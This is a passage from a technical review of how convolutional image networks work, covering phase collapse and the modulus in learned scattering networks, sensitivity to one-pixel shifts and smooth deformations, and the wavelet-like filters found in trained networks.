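This skip connection lowered the top-1 error to 30.1 per cent, against 30.2 for ResNet-18, and the top-5 error to 11.0 per cent, against 10.9. Guth and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that position sometimes carries information, since the sky, for instance, is usually at the top of a picture. The next layer can then use the phase where it helps and ignore it elsewhere. The version that matches ResNet-18 therefore keeps some phase information, and removing phase everywhere leaves the error almost 6 points higher than ResNet-18's.

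The opposite arm of the experiment keeps the phase and reduces the amplitude. It replaces |z| with

e^(iφ) max(|z| − b, 0), where z = |z| e^(iφ),

and learns a threshold b for every channel. Guth and colleagues also tried smoother functions that compress the amplitude and leave the phase alone. To check that the outcome does not depend on wavelets, they repeated the comparison in an ordinary ResNet-18 with learned filters and no biases, where the sign of a real number takes the place of the phase. The table gives top-1 error in per cent.

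| Non-linearity | Learned scattering, CIFAR-10 | With skip connection, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 without biases, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus or absolute value | 11.7 | 7.7 | 35.3 |
| Soft-thresholding | 36.7 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| Hyperbolic tangent of the amplitude | 40.7 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| Soft-sign, \|z\|/(1 + \|z\|) | 39.9 | 19.5 | 49.3 |
| Sigmoid of the amplitude | 38.5 | 17.0 | not reported |
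| Rectifier | not tested | not tested | 32.6 |

The phase-preserving versions do far worse in every case. Without the skip connection, their error is higher than the 27.7 per cent of fixed scattering, which learns no mixing.

To see why, suppose that two classes of texture produce wavelet outputs of amplitude 1 and 3 at some frequency, and that the texture can be in any position. A short shift multiplies the output by a phase, up to an error that Guth and colleagues bound by the filter's bandwidth times the length of the shift. The phase is therefore random, and the average output is zero for both classes. A threshold of 0.5 reduces the amplitudes to 0.5 and 2.5, but the averages are still zero. The modulus gives averages of 1 and 3. A linear classifier's average score on each class depends only on that class's average input, so the classifier can separate the two classes only after the modulus.

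The handicap also has a simpler explanation. A chain of linear steps and sign-preserving thresholds, without biases, maps −x to the negative of its output for x. Apart from the effect of the normalisation steps, a photograph and its negative therefore get opposite representations, and evidence for "cat" in one becomes evidence against it in the other. The modulus avoids this, but so does any other non-linearity that isn't odd, including the rectifier. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against thresholding as the sole mechanism, but weaker evidence for the modulus.

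Earlier results with thresholds fit this reading. The sparse code of 2019 requires α ≥ 0, so it discards signs as well as small values. In the 2020 network, a rectifier preceded every threshold. A smaller test in the 2020 paper, with a single learned layer, also supports it. On MNIST, soft-thresholding did about as well as the absolute value (1.4 per cent error against 1.3) because the digits are centred and their average images differ. On CIFAR-10, where objects vary in position and the average images are nearly uniform, soft-thresholding gave an error of 34.8 per cent and the absolute value 28.1 per cent.

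Guth and colleagues also argue that repeated thresholding adds little. They prove that, in an idealised case where the phases left by one threshold are uniform and independent of the amplitudes, no further rotation of the coordinates can make the result much sparser, and the sum of the amplitudes can fall by at most about 11 per cent. A second threshold then has almost nothing to remove, whereas each further modulus creates new averages that can differ between classes.

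### How rectifiers can add up to a modulus

Ordinary networks use real filters and rectifiers, so a result about complex moduli needs a bridge. Take a complex wavelet with output z = |z| e^(iφ), and turn it into a family of real filters by rotating its phase by α and keeping the real part. The output of such a filter is

Re(e^(−iα) z) = |z| cos(φ − α),

and the rectifier sets it to zero where the cosine is negative. Averaging over all phases α gives

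(1/2π) ∫ ReLU(|z| cos(φ − α)) dα = (|z|/2π) ∫_(−π/2)^(π/2) cos t dt = |z|/π.

The phase φ disappears because α runs over the full circle, and the positive half of a cosine has area 2. So a layer of rectified filters that differ only in phase, followed by a layer that sums their outputs with equal weights, computes a modulus.

A network has only a few filters, so the number of phases matters. With four equally spaced phases, the sum of the rectified outputs is

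|Re z| + |Im z| = |z| (|cos φ| + |sin φ|),

which is |z| when φ is 0 and 1.41|z| when φ is 45 degrees. A pattern that merely shifts can thus change the sum by 41 per cent. Guth and colleagues describe four phases as a good approximation, which is generous for a quantity that should stay constant. With eight phases the sum varies between 2.41|z| and 2.61|z|, or by about 8 per cent. Later averaging over positions would smooth out part of either ripple.

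A single rectifier already does half the job, because

ReLU(a) = ½(a + |a|).

The rectifier outputs half the sum of a number and its absolute value, so it passes on both, much like the skip connection in the learned scattering network. This may be why the ResNet without biases had an error of 32.6 per cent with the rectifier and 35.3 per cent with the absolute value. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) uses the same fact in a network with ten frozen filters, five and their negatives. If a filter outputs *a*, its negative outputs −*a*. After rectification, the sum of the two is |*a*| and the difference is *a*, so the next layer can recover both.

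### What the substitutions establish

Two separate designs reach the accuracy of ResNet-18 without training any spatial filters, and *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* shows that biases between layers are unnecessary too. However, the learned scattering network uses many more weights to do this. On ImageNet, the version with skip connections has 62.8 million weights, compared with 11.7 million for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, it has 83.1 million, about 300 times as many as the 0.27 million in the ResNet-20 it narrowly beats.

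The description "no learned spatial filters" is also slightly too strong. The skip connection passes the outputs of eight wavelets and a low-pass filter to the next mixing matrix without a modulus. The matrix can weight and add these outputs, so training can build a new spatial filter for each pair of channels from the nine fixed ones. The version without skip connections cannot do this, so its error of 35.9 per cent is a better measure of what strictly fixed filters with a modulus can do.

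Learned mixing of channels, by contrast, is essential in all these experiments. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by removing learning from parts of ResNets that keep spatial filtering and channel mixing in separate steps. Networks that learned only the mixing, with spatial filters frozen at their random starting values, performed nearly as well as fully learned ones, while networks that learned only the spatial filters did far worse. The comparison is somewhat uneven because most of the weights are in the mixing. With 256 channels and 3 by 3 filters, a layer has 2,304 spatial weights and 65,536 mixing weights.

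If random filters do nearly as well as fixed wavelets, the wavelets' success is weak evidence that wavelets in particular are needed. The paper notes, however, that not every fixed filter works. Random settings also did badly in *Parametric Scattering Networks*, which had no learned mixing between the layers to make up for them. Even with a wide residual network on top, they reached 85.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.3 per cent for the standard wavelets. Well-designed filters seem to matter most when the rest of the cascade is fixed.

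In the largest recent test of fixed filters, *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) trained a more modern architecture, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data) with all its spatial filters frozen. Every layer used the same eight filters, taken from a mathematical theory of smoothing at different scales. Top-1 accuracy was 82.5 per cent, a quarter of a percentage point below the original network. With eight filters taken from trained networks, it was 82.7 per cent. This confirms at a much higher accuracy that a network does not need to learn its spatial filters. But ConvNeXt has no modulus, and its mixing layers are ordinary learned ones.

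The experiments show that a network restricted to moduli can match one particular ordinary network, and that removing every means of merging opposite phases greatly reduces accuracy, but they do not show that ordinary networks compute moduli. By the identity above, rectified filters could add up to a modulus if a network had the right filters at the right phases and summed them evenly. To find out whether trained networks contain such groups of filters, one would have to examine their weights, because accuracy alone can't show it.

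Researchers still build on these designs. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) trains a network with fixed wavelets and learned channel mixing, and compares random starting weights with weights obtained without labels. The adjustable texture network in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* also learns connections between neighbouring branches of the channel tree. *Beyond classification* (2026) uses a two-scale scattering transform followed by learned layers as one of its benchmarks for estimating the properties of merging galaxies.

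The learned scattering network reaches 69.9 per cent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, almost 13 points below ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, itself a small model, and more than 20 points below the best learned networks, which have used far more training data. ConvNeXt loses almost nothing when its spatial filters are frozen, so fixing the filters cannot explain most of the 13-point gap. The other possible causes are the non-linearity, the arrangement of the layers and the training recipe, which was half as long for the scattering network. Nobody has yet separated their effects by changing one part at a time.

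## How stable trained networks are to shifts and deformations

If trained networks work like scattering transforms, moving an image by one pixel should hardly affect their output. Ordinary networks often fail this test.

### One-pixel shifts can change the answer

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and checked whether the top answers of several standard networks changed. In the crop test, they cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to fit the network, then repeated this with the square moved by one pixel. In the black-frame test, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a 224 by 224 pixel black background, and moved it by one pixel. The table gives the percentage of images for which the top answer changed. PyTorch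 and Keras are software packages that supply separately trained versions of the networks.

| Network | Crop | Black frame |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2 | 18 |
| VGG16, Keras | 5 | 11 |
| ResNet50, PyTorch | 6.1 | 20 |
| ResNet50, Keras | 14 | 29 |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 6.8 | 19 |

A person cannot see these shifts. Azulay and Weiss applied the same kind of shift to every image rather than searching for especially harmful ones. The black-frame figures overstate the problem somewhat, because few training images look like a small photograph in a large black frame. But even with ordinary crops, the answer changed for 5 to 14 per cent of images.

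### Aliasing

Subsampling, the step in which a network keeps only every second position, makes the network sensitive to shifts. Convolution doesn't cause this, because it commutes with shifts. Suppose a pattern alternates between 1 and −1 from pixel to pixel. Keeping the even positions gives a constant 1, but after a one-pixel shift it gives a constant −1. The coarser grid can only represent waves with a period of at least four original pixels. Shorter waves appear as longer ones, an effect called aliasing.

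Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small cell, has the same problem. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives the example of the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The largest values in successive pairs are 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal shifts by one position, they become 1, 1, 1, 1.

Many networks end by averaging each channel over all positions. Azulay and Weiss prove that shifts do not change this average if the channel contains no frequencies too high for its sampling grid. Otherwise, exact invariance generally holds only for shifts by a multiple of the network's total subsampling factor. This factor is 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so the guarantee covers only one in 3,600 (60 × 60) shifts. They also trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of their networks. A one-pixel shift changed the answers of classifiers trained on early layers less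 than 5 per cent of the time, and this rate rose with depth.

A scattering transform mostly avoids aliasing because it drops pixels only from envelopes that are already smooth.

### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then dropping positions, and puts a small fixed blur between them. With blur weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the example above gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75 everywhere after it. These two outputs are much closer to each other than the two without the blur.

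Zhang retrained several networks with this change. In the table, consistency is the percentage of cases where a network gives the same answer for two different shifts of an image. The blurs are the widest Zhang tested on each dataset.

| Network and training | Consistency, original | Consistency, blurred | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 78.2 | 82.5 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
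| ResNet50, ImageNet | 89.2 | 91.3 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10, no shifted copies | 88.1 | 98.1 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10, with shifted copies | 96.6 | 98.8 | 93.4 | 93.2 |

The blur removed most of the inconsistency on CIFAR-10 but only about a fifth on ImageNet. When Azulay and Weiss ran their black-frame test on Zhang's ImageNet networks, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15 per cent of the time.

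Non-linearities can reintroduce high frequencies that blurring removed. For example, a single spike blurred with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and then subsampled gives either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on where the spike was. Both add up to 8, so the average is invariant. But if the next layer subtracts 5 and applies a rectifier, the first signal becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, so the average now depends on the spike's position.

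Other remedies give stronger guarantees. A network that never subsamples is fully invariant, and on CIFAR-10 Azulay and Weiss found that one was about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling, but this approach takes too much computation for large images. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) instead uses the image to choose which positions the network keeps, so that the grid moves with the image. These networks gave the same answer for every shift tested, even before training, with no loss of accuracy. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) points out that this method does not cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel, and proposes a network without aliasing that does. These are special designs, and modern networks "still struggle" with small realistic image transformations, according to the title of *Lost in Translation* (2024).

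### Learned invariance to familiar images

Standard training already includes randomly shifted crops, so a network could learn to ignore shifts despite aliasing. Azulay and Weiss found that networks do learn this, but mainly for images that resemble the training set. They measured how typical each test image was by comparing its features with those of its ten nearest training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for the most typical images, but changed it nearly 30 per cent of the time for the least typical.

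Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. For instance, nearly all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers show the dog's face in close-up, so a network can fit the training set without becoming invariant for distant terriers.

Zhang's experiments also suggest that training does little to encourage general invariance. Making the weights of a five-pixel blur trainable instead of fixed reduced consistency on CIFAR-10 from 98.4 to 97.3 per cent and left accuracy about the same.

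### Networks with and without pooling

Engineers long assumed that pooling layers made networks stable to deformations, but many later networks have few pooling layers and are at least as accurate. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the assumption in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018).

To deform an ImageNet photograph, they placed a 5 by 5 grid of control points on it and moved each point by a random amount, up to 10 pixels in each direction. They interpolated smoothly between these displacements and resampled the image. For the smaller CIFAR-10 images, they used a 3 by 3 grid and a limit of 2 pixels. For each layer r, they then computed

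d(r(x), r(x_τ)) / median of d(r(x), r(y)),

where x_τ is the deformed image, y is an unrelated image and d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. A value of 0 means that the layer ignores the deformation. A value of 1 means that the deformation changes the layer as much as swapping in another photograph.

One study compared two methods of downsampling on ImageNet and five on CIFAR-10, including max-pooling, average-pooling and learned filters applied at every second position. Before training, the networks with pooling were clearly more stable. After training, all the networks had nearly the same stability at each layer, because those without pooling had become stable and those with pooling had lost some of their stability.

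The smoothness of the filters explains much of this convergence. A smooth filter, whose neighbouring weights are similar, acts like a blur combined with a coarser filter, so it can have the same effect as a pooling layer. Ruderman and colleagues found that smoothing the random initial filters made untrained networks more stable, and that training made filters smoother on both datasets. They also built artificial tasks in which each class consisted of deformed copies of a single handwritten digit, and found that networks learned smoother filters when the deformations were stronger.

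When Ruderman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels, networks with different pooling ended with different patterns of stability. The common pattern that emerges with real labels therefore depends on the labels as well as the images.

Ruderman and colleagues conclude that pooling makes networks too stable at first and that training has to counteract this. Stability did fall during training, but the measurements do not show that the initial stability was harmful. The experiment did not compare deformations with other changes, so it cannot rule out that the networks became more sensitive to every kind of change.

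### Relative stability

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, where a diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation with a smooth inverse. They object that the earlier shift tests either produced images unlike those in the training set or cropped the image, which changes what is visible at the border.

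Their deformations keep the edges of the image fixed. For a point with coordinates (a, b) between 0 and 1, the horizontal displacement is

Σ C_ij sin(iπa) sin(jπb), summed over whole numbers i, j ≥ 1 with i² + j² ≤ c².

The vertical displacement has the same form with its own coefficients. Each C_ij is a Gaussian random variable with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²). T controls the size of the deformation, and c controls its finest detail. This distribution is as random as possible for a fixed average squared gradient, so the samples are typical deformations of that size rather than ones chosen to fool a network.

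For the main comparison, Petrini and colleagues set c = 3 and chose T to give displacements of about one pixel. Only four waves then satisfy the limit on i and j. These settings stretch a 32 by 32 image locally by around 10 per cent.

They measure relative stability by

R_f = ⟨‖f(x_τ) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩.

Here f is the network's output, and η is random noise whose norm equals the typical change in pixel values caused by the deformations. The brackets denote the median over test images and over random deformations or noise. When R_f = 1, a smooth deformation changes the output as much as noise of the same size does. When R_f = 0.01, the deformation changes the output about a tenth as much as the noise does, because R_f compares squared changes.

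Before training, R_f was close to 1 for every architecture and dataset tested. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for strong architectures (ResNets and EfficientNets) on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This gain in stability built up gradually, with R_f falling from layer to layer.

Petrini and colleagues then trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, ranging from fully connected networks, which have no convolutions, to EfficientNets. Across these architectures, the logarithms of R_f and of the test error had a correlation of 0.97. The error ε followed

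ε ≈ 0.2 √R_f,

so an R_f of 0.01 goes with an error of about 2 per cent, and an R_f of 0.1 with about 6 per cent. Depth and the presence of skip connections predicted the error much less well.

### Networks that do not become stable

By contrast, a simple fully connected network with four hidden layers started with R_f near 1, and training on the full dataset increased it. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, reports more generally that shallow fully connected networks can be poor at learning invariance to smooth deformations. In such cases, a method that does not learn its features may be the better choice.

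LeNet, an early convolutional network with two convolutional layers, reached an R_f of only about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets tested, including MNIST. Since LeNet still classifies handwritten digits well, a network can be accurate on an easy task despite low relative stability.

Strong networks also need enough data. On CIFAR-10, R_f began to fall only with about 1,000 training images. It kept falling as the number of training images, P, grew, and for ResNets it was roughly proportional to 1/P over part of the range. Petrini and colleagues obtain the same rate in a simple model where the label depends on only one direction in the input space. The model's weights in other directions shrink like 1/√P, so its squared response to changes in those directions shrinks like 1/P.

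This threshold fits the earlier experiments in which fixed wavelet layers helped a network trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images but not one trained on all 50,000. A network cannot learn the stability that the wavelets provide from only 100 images.

### Why noise sensitivity matters

R_f is the ratio D_f/G_f, where D_f is the squared response to deformations and G_f is the squared response to noise, each divided by the typical squared distance between the outputs for two different test images. The table gives the correlation of each with the test error, again using logarithms. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

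| Dataset | Ratio, R_f | Deformations, D_f | Noise, G_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.62 | −0.85 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.72 | −0.68 |
| SVHN | 0.81 | 0.87 | −0.28 |
| MNIST | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.43 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.69 | −0.66 |

The numbers are negative because more accurate networks were more sensitive to noise. On CIFAR-10, noise sensitivity alone predicted accuracy better than stability to deformations alone. Relative stability is a good indicator of accuracy on all five datasets, but CIFAR-10 makes it look better than it is, since the figure of 0.97 is the highest in the table. On SVHN, absolute stability predicted accuracy better than relative stability did.

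Petrini and colleagues explain the role of noise by how steeply the network's output changes near a boundary between classes. Suppose the label depends only on horizontal position, and two training points with different labels lie just left and right of the boundary but far apart vertically. A network that ignores vertical position must change its output steeply across the boundary to fit both points. Its output is then equally steep along the whole boundary, even where there are no training points. A network that uses vertical position can fit both points with a gentle slope, but it learns less about where the boundary runs.

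A good network should therefore be steep in directions that change the label and flat in those that do not. Noise has a component in nearly every direction, so G_f grows with the steepness. As training data increase, the network learns to ignore deformations, which lowers D_f, but its output also becomes steeper overall, which raises D_f. D_f can therefore rise or fall. Dividing by G_f removes much of the effect of overall steepness. For example, if two networks both have D_f = 0.04, but G_f is 0.04 for one and 1 for the other, their absolute stability is the same. Their R_f values are 1 and 0.04, and only the second network responds differently to deformations than to noise.

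### How trained layers become stable

A layer can reduce its response to deformations in two ways. Spatial pooling averages over neighbouring positions, either in a dedicated pooling layer or through smooth learned filters. Channel pooling combines channels that respond to transformed versions of the same pattern, such as an edge at several angles.

Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, separated the effects of spatial pooling and channel pooling by randomly rewiring the channels between successive layers of trained VGG networks. Rewiring keeps each small filter intact, which preserves spatial pooling, but destroys any coordination between channels. It would not affect R_f if the networks relied only on spatial pooling, and R_f would stop falling with depth if they relied only on channel pooling. The result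 was in between, so the networks used both.

The filters of VGG11 fit this result. On CIFAR-10, training made the filters smoother in layers 2 to 6 but not in layers 1, 7 and 8. Rewiring reduced the stability gained in layers 1, 7 and 8 more than in layers 2 to 6. On ImageNet, training made the filters smoother in every layer except the first.

Tomasini and colleagues also studied an artificial task that spatial pooling can solve. Each image has two bright pixels on an empty background, and the task is to determine whether they are closer together than a given distance. Small movements of the pixels do not change the answer. Trained networks solved the task with nearly uniform filters, so each layer in effect blurred its input.

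Suppose the layers up to a given depth spread a single pixel over a width A. In one dimension and without subsampling, the pixel becomes a bell curve of that width. Its squared norm is proportional to 1/A, and the squared norm of the change caused by a one-pixel shift is proportional to 1/A³. The response to deformations, relative to the signal, therefore falls like 1/A².

The rectifier prevents blurring from also averaging out noise, because it removes the negative values that would otherwise cancel the positive ones. The sum of 100 independent noise values of typical size 1 is usually about 10. After rectification, each value averages about 0.4 and the sum is about 40. Because of this build-up, the relative response to noise grows in proportion to A, and the ratio of the two responses falls like 1/A³. Doubling the width then reduces relative sensitivity to an eighth. In the version with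 subsampling, the ratio falls like 1/A². Measurements on trained networks agreed with both predictions.

This explains how stability to deformations and sensitivity to noise can grow together, without invoking class boundaries. It is unclear how much of the effect in real networks comes from rectified noise and how much from steeper boundaries. Adding noise to the CIFAR-10 training images did not remove the correlations with test error.

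### Stability before training

Some theorems guarantee stability even for networks without wavelets. Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, study networks in which each layer takes small patches, applies a nonexpansive non-linear map to each, and then blurs the result. For n layers whose last blur has width σ_n, they prove

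‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ( C₁ (1 + n) ‖∇τ‖ + C₂ ‖τ‖/σ_n ) ‖x‖.

Bietti and Mairal's bound, like Mallat's, has one term that depends on the stretching and another that depends on the displacement divided by the final width. But their theorem assumes some initial smoothing of the image, and finer smoothing requires more layers. Mallat's bound holds uniformly at all frequencies.

For images, the constant C₁ grows with the cube of the patch width relative to the preceding blur, so doubling the patch width makes it about eight times larger. This favours many layers with small filters. The bound also holds for networks with ordinary rectifiers, but with an extra factor equal to the product of the norms of all the layers, which can become large during training.

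The proof depends on the blur between layers. Ruderman and colleagues observed that smooth filters act like pooling, which agrees with their experiment on smoothed random filters and suggests how a network without pooling layers could gain similar stability.

*On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) studies extremely wide networks, whose weights hardly change during training. Such a network behaves like a linear classifier on features determined by its random initial weights. With rectifiers, and still assuming blurs between layers, these features satisfy a weaker bound, whose main term grows like √‖∇τ‖ instead of ‖∇τ‖, so making a small stretch a hundred times smaller reduces this term only tenfold. The stronger bound holds if training changes only the last layer. On digit images, the distance caused by small deformations did grow faster for the features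 that arise from training all layers than for those that arise from training only the last.

These results do not explain the low R_f of accurate networks. An untrained network can be stable to deformations, but Petrini and colleagues found that it is about equally stable to noise, so R_f stays near 1. Results for networks whose weights hardly move also cannot explain how filters change during ordinary training.

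### Stability by design and stability from data

A scattering transform is stable without training, and its stability bounds hold for every image and for the worst deformation of a given size. Trained networks learn their stability from examples. The measurements of R_f cover typical deformations of test images that resemble the training set, and the one-pixel tests show that a network can be much less reliable on unfamiliar images.

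Scattering never magnifies a difference between inputs, whereas accurate trained networks become more sensitive to noise. This is evidence against fixed scattering as a literal description of what trained networks compute. It is more consistent with Mallat's 2016 framework, in which a network shrinks differences along the symmetries of the task and keeps the classes apart.

Petrini and colleagues did not include a scattering transform among their 15 architectures. The theorems do not determine its R_f, because they give upper bounds on its responses to deformations and to noise, which do not bound the ratio of the two. All 15 architectures date from 2019 or earlier, so the formula ε ≈ 0.2 √R_f may not hold for newer designs.

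The correlation also doesn't show that relative stability causes accuracy. The newer architectures in the comparison improve on the older ones in many ways, any of which could lower both R_f and the error. For example, Tomasini and colleagues suggest that pooling probably works better when a network has extracted better features.

Changing a network's stability directly is a better test of whether stability improves accuracy. Zhang's blur made networks more stable to shifts, and it raised ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point for ResNet50 and by almost nothing for AlexNet. On CIFAR-10, the blur raised accuracy by 1.4 points when the training set contained no shifted copies and lowered it slightly when it did. Built-in stability to shifts therefore seems to help most when the network cannot learn it from the data. For deformations, Petrini and colleagues trained ResNet18 on randomly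 deformed images, but this changed R_f only modestly, so the experiment could not test whether a large reduction in R_f would lower the error as their formula predicts.

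## What the filters and weights of trained networks look like

The weights of trained networks provide evidence on two open questions: whether rectified filters add up to moduli, and whether symmetries organise the channels as Mallat's framework predicts.

### Wavelets in the first layer

First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so they are easy to display as small pictures. In networks trained on photographs, many of these filters show a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the edge. They are close to Gabor filters, which are Morlet wavelets without the small correction that gives Morlet wavelets a mean of zero.

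In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out that many first-layer filters in InceptionV1, a Google network trained on ImageNet, differ only in rotation, scale and hue. They add that a fully connected network trained on images also learns Gabor filters, repeated at many positions. These striped filters therefore can't be a by-product of convolution.

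Olah and colleagues judged the filters' resemblance to wavelets mostly by eye. They did not fit a wavelet formula to the filters or report a fitting error, and they chose a version of InceptionV1 with unusually clean weights.

Learned first-layer filters differ most clearly from the wavelets of a scattering transform in how they handle colour. The wavelets filter each colour channel separately, but many learned filters respond to contrasts between opposite hues, with one hue on each side of the filter. Rotating such a filter by half a turn swaps the two sides, and so does moving both hues halfway round the colour wheel, so direction and hue are linked in these filters.

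Networks such as VGG use 3 by 3 filters even in the first layer. Finding blurs and derivatives in filters this small shows nothing about training, because every 3 by 3 filter, even a random one, is a weighted sum of the same nine blurs and derivatives. Each of the nine is the product of a horizontal and a vertical filter, both chosen from a blur (1, 2, 1), a slope (−1, 0, 1) and a curvature (1, −2, 1).

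Olah and colleagues briefly mention "complex Gabor" detectors in an early layer. The name comes from neuroscience, where complex cells respond to stripes in one direction regardless of the stripes' exact position, much as the modulus of a wavelet output does. They do not measure how much the detectors' response changes when the stripes move.

### Transformed copies in InceptionV1

Weights in deeper layers are hard to interpret when shown as pictures, so Olah and colleagues studied what makes each channel respond. They found families of channels. Within each family, the channels detect transformed versions of the same pattern.

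| Transformation | Example | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Ten detectors for curves at different angles | Mostly early layers |
| Size | Circle detectors | Small circles in early layers, large ones later |
| Hue | A spot of one hue surrounded by the opposite hue | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Mirror image | Dog snouts facing left and right | Middle layers |
| Other | Dog heads with long and short snouts | Not specified |

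Rotating images that activate one curve detector makes the others respond in turn, which is evidence that they detect the same feature at different orientations.

The weights between layers provide a stricter test, because Mallat's framework predicts that they repeat along the symmetry. Olah and colleagues write this as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where T replaces each channel by its transformed copy. They find this pattern, at least approximately, between two layers of curve detectors. Each later detector receives positive weights from earlier detectors with the same orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite one, and the spatial arrangement of the weights rotates with the curve.

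The weights between two layers of hue detectors are even closer to the theory. They are positive between equal hues, negative between slightly different hues and near zero between very different ones. They therefore form a small filter along the colour wheel, with a positive centre and negative sides, much like the wavelets that Sifre's joint transform applies across directions.

InceptionV1 also has examples of the two-layer pattern in Mallat's framework, in which the first layer turns a symmetry into a movement between channels and the second averages it out. In one example, a layer detects boundaries between colour and black-and-white at several angles. The next layer combines these detectors into detectors for a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, which respond equally at every angle. This is a concrete case of channel pooling, for which the rewiring experiments on VGG networks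 gave only indirect evidence.

These examples are the best evidence so far for the prediction that symmetries organise the channels, but Olah and colleagues found the families by hand and picked some of the units because their weights were easy to read. Some families lack a member, and some members have slightly different connections. Olah and colleagues write that the vast majority of features in early layers seem to vary by rotation, hue, scale or a combination of these, but they give no such estimate for deeper layers.

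The families in deeper layers also fit the theory less well. Mallat works with continuous groups, which contain arbitrarily small symmetries, but a mirror reflection can't be made arbitrarily small. Snout length varies continuously, but like the style of a chair, it has no equivalent in images of most other objects.

Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which half the units had 16 rotated copies by design and the other half were invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was very poor because they did not tune it, but it learned counterparts of many families they had found in InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and the direction of fur. The families were therefore not just a product of how the researchers sorted channels.

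### Depthwise filters

Many newer networks separate spatial filtering from channel mixing. A depthwise convolution applies a separate spatial filter to each channel, and a 1×1 layer then mixes the channels. An ordinary layer that maps 100 channels to 200 has 20,000 spatial filters, while the depthwise version has 100.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected over a million trained filters of each of two sizes, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7. They trained a small network to compress each filter into a single number and reconstruct it, which arranged the shapes along a line. About ten shapes covered most of the filters:

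- spots with a surround of the opposite sign, either bright or dark in the centre, which resemble the difference of two Gaussians
- first derivatives of such spots, which respond to edges
- second derivatives, which respond to thin lines
- crosses, again with either sign.

The method classified 97 per cent of the filters in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, about 80 per cent in HorNet and MogaNet, and 57 per cent in ConvMixer. It counted a 7 by 7 filter as classified if the filter's cosine similarity to the nearest template was above 0.7. This criterion was fairly loose, because at 0.7 the template accounts for only half of the filter's energy. But a random filter of this size typically has a similarity of only about 0.14 to a given template, so chance cannot explain the result.

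These shapes occurred in all layers, but in ordinary convolutions Babaiee and colleagues saw no structure beyond the first layers. This does not necessarily mean that ordinary networks compute something different, because a kernel that looks like noise can be a weighted sum of several simple ones.

Most of the shapes are wavelets in a broad sense, since they are small, smooth and nearly zero in mean. The 6,624 filters in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny are near-copies of about ten shapes. This repetition is consistent with the scattering model, in which the wavelet bank contains each filter once but the transform applies the same few wavelets to every channel. But a scattering transform passes each channel through many wavelets, while a depthwise layer applies only one filter to each channel.

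The match with Morlet wavelets in particular is weaker. The imaginary part of a Morlet wavelet resembles a first derivative and its real part resembles a second derivative in the same direction, and the modulus is computed from both. In ConvNeXtV2, first derivatives are common, but second derivatives are the rarest of the recognised shapes. A network could build second derivatives over several layers, but the filters provide no direct evidence of this.

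Crosses have no counterpart in the scattering model. They become more common with depth in ConvNeXtV2 and make up nearly all the recognised shapes in its last convolutional layer. Babaiee and colleagues do not know why they arise. EfficientNet-B4 has few crosses but learns solid squares in one layer, so the shapes depend partly on the architecture.

### Eight filters instead of thousands

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, tested how few filter shapes a network needs. They started with 50 templates and repeatedly removed the one whose removal affected ConvNeXtV2 Tiny least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about eight were left. After a second search near the best templates, they replaced every filter f in several trained networks with the closest match of the form af′ + b, where f′ is one of the eight and a and b are numbers.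 The table gives the networks' ImageNet accuracy in per cent, without retraining.

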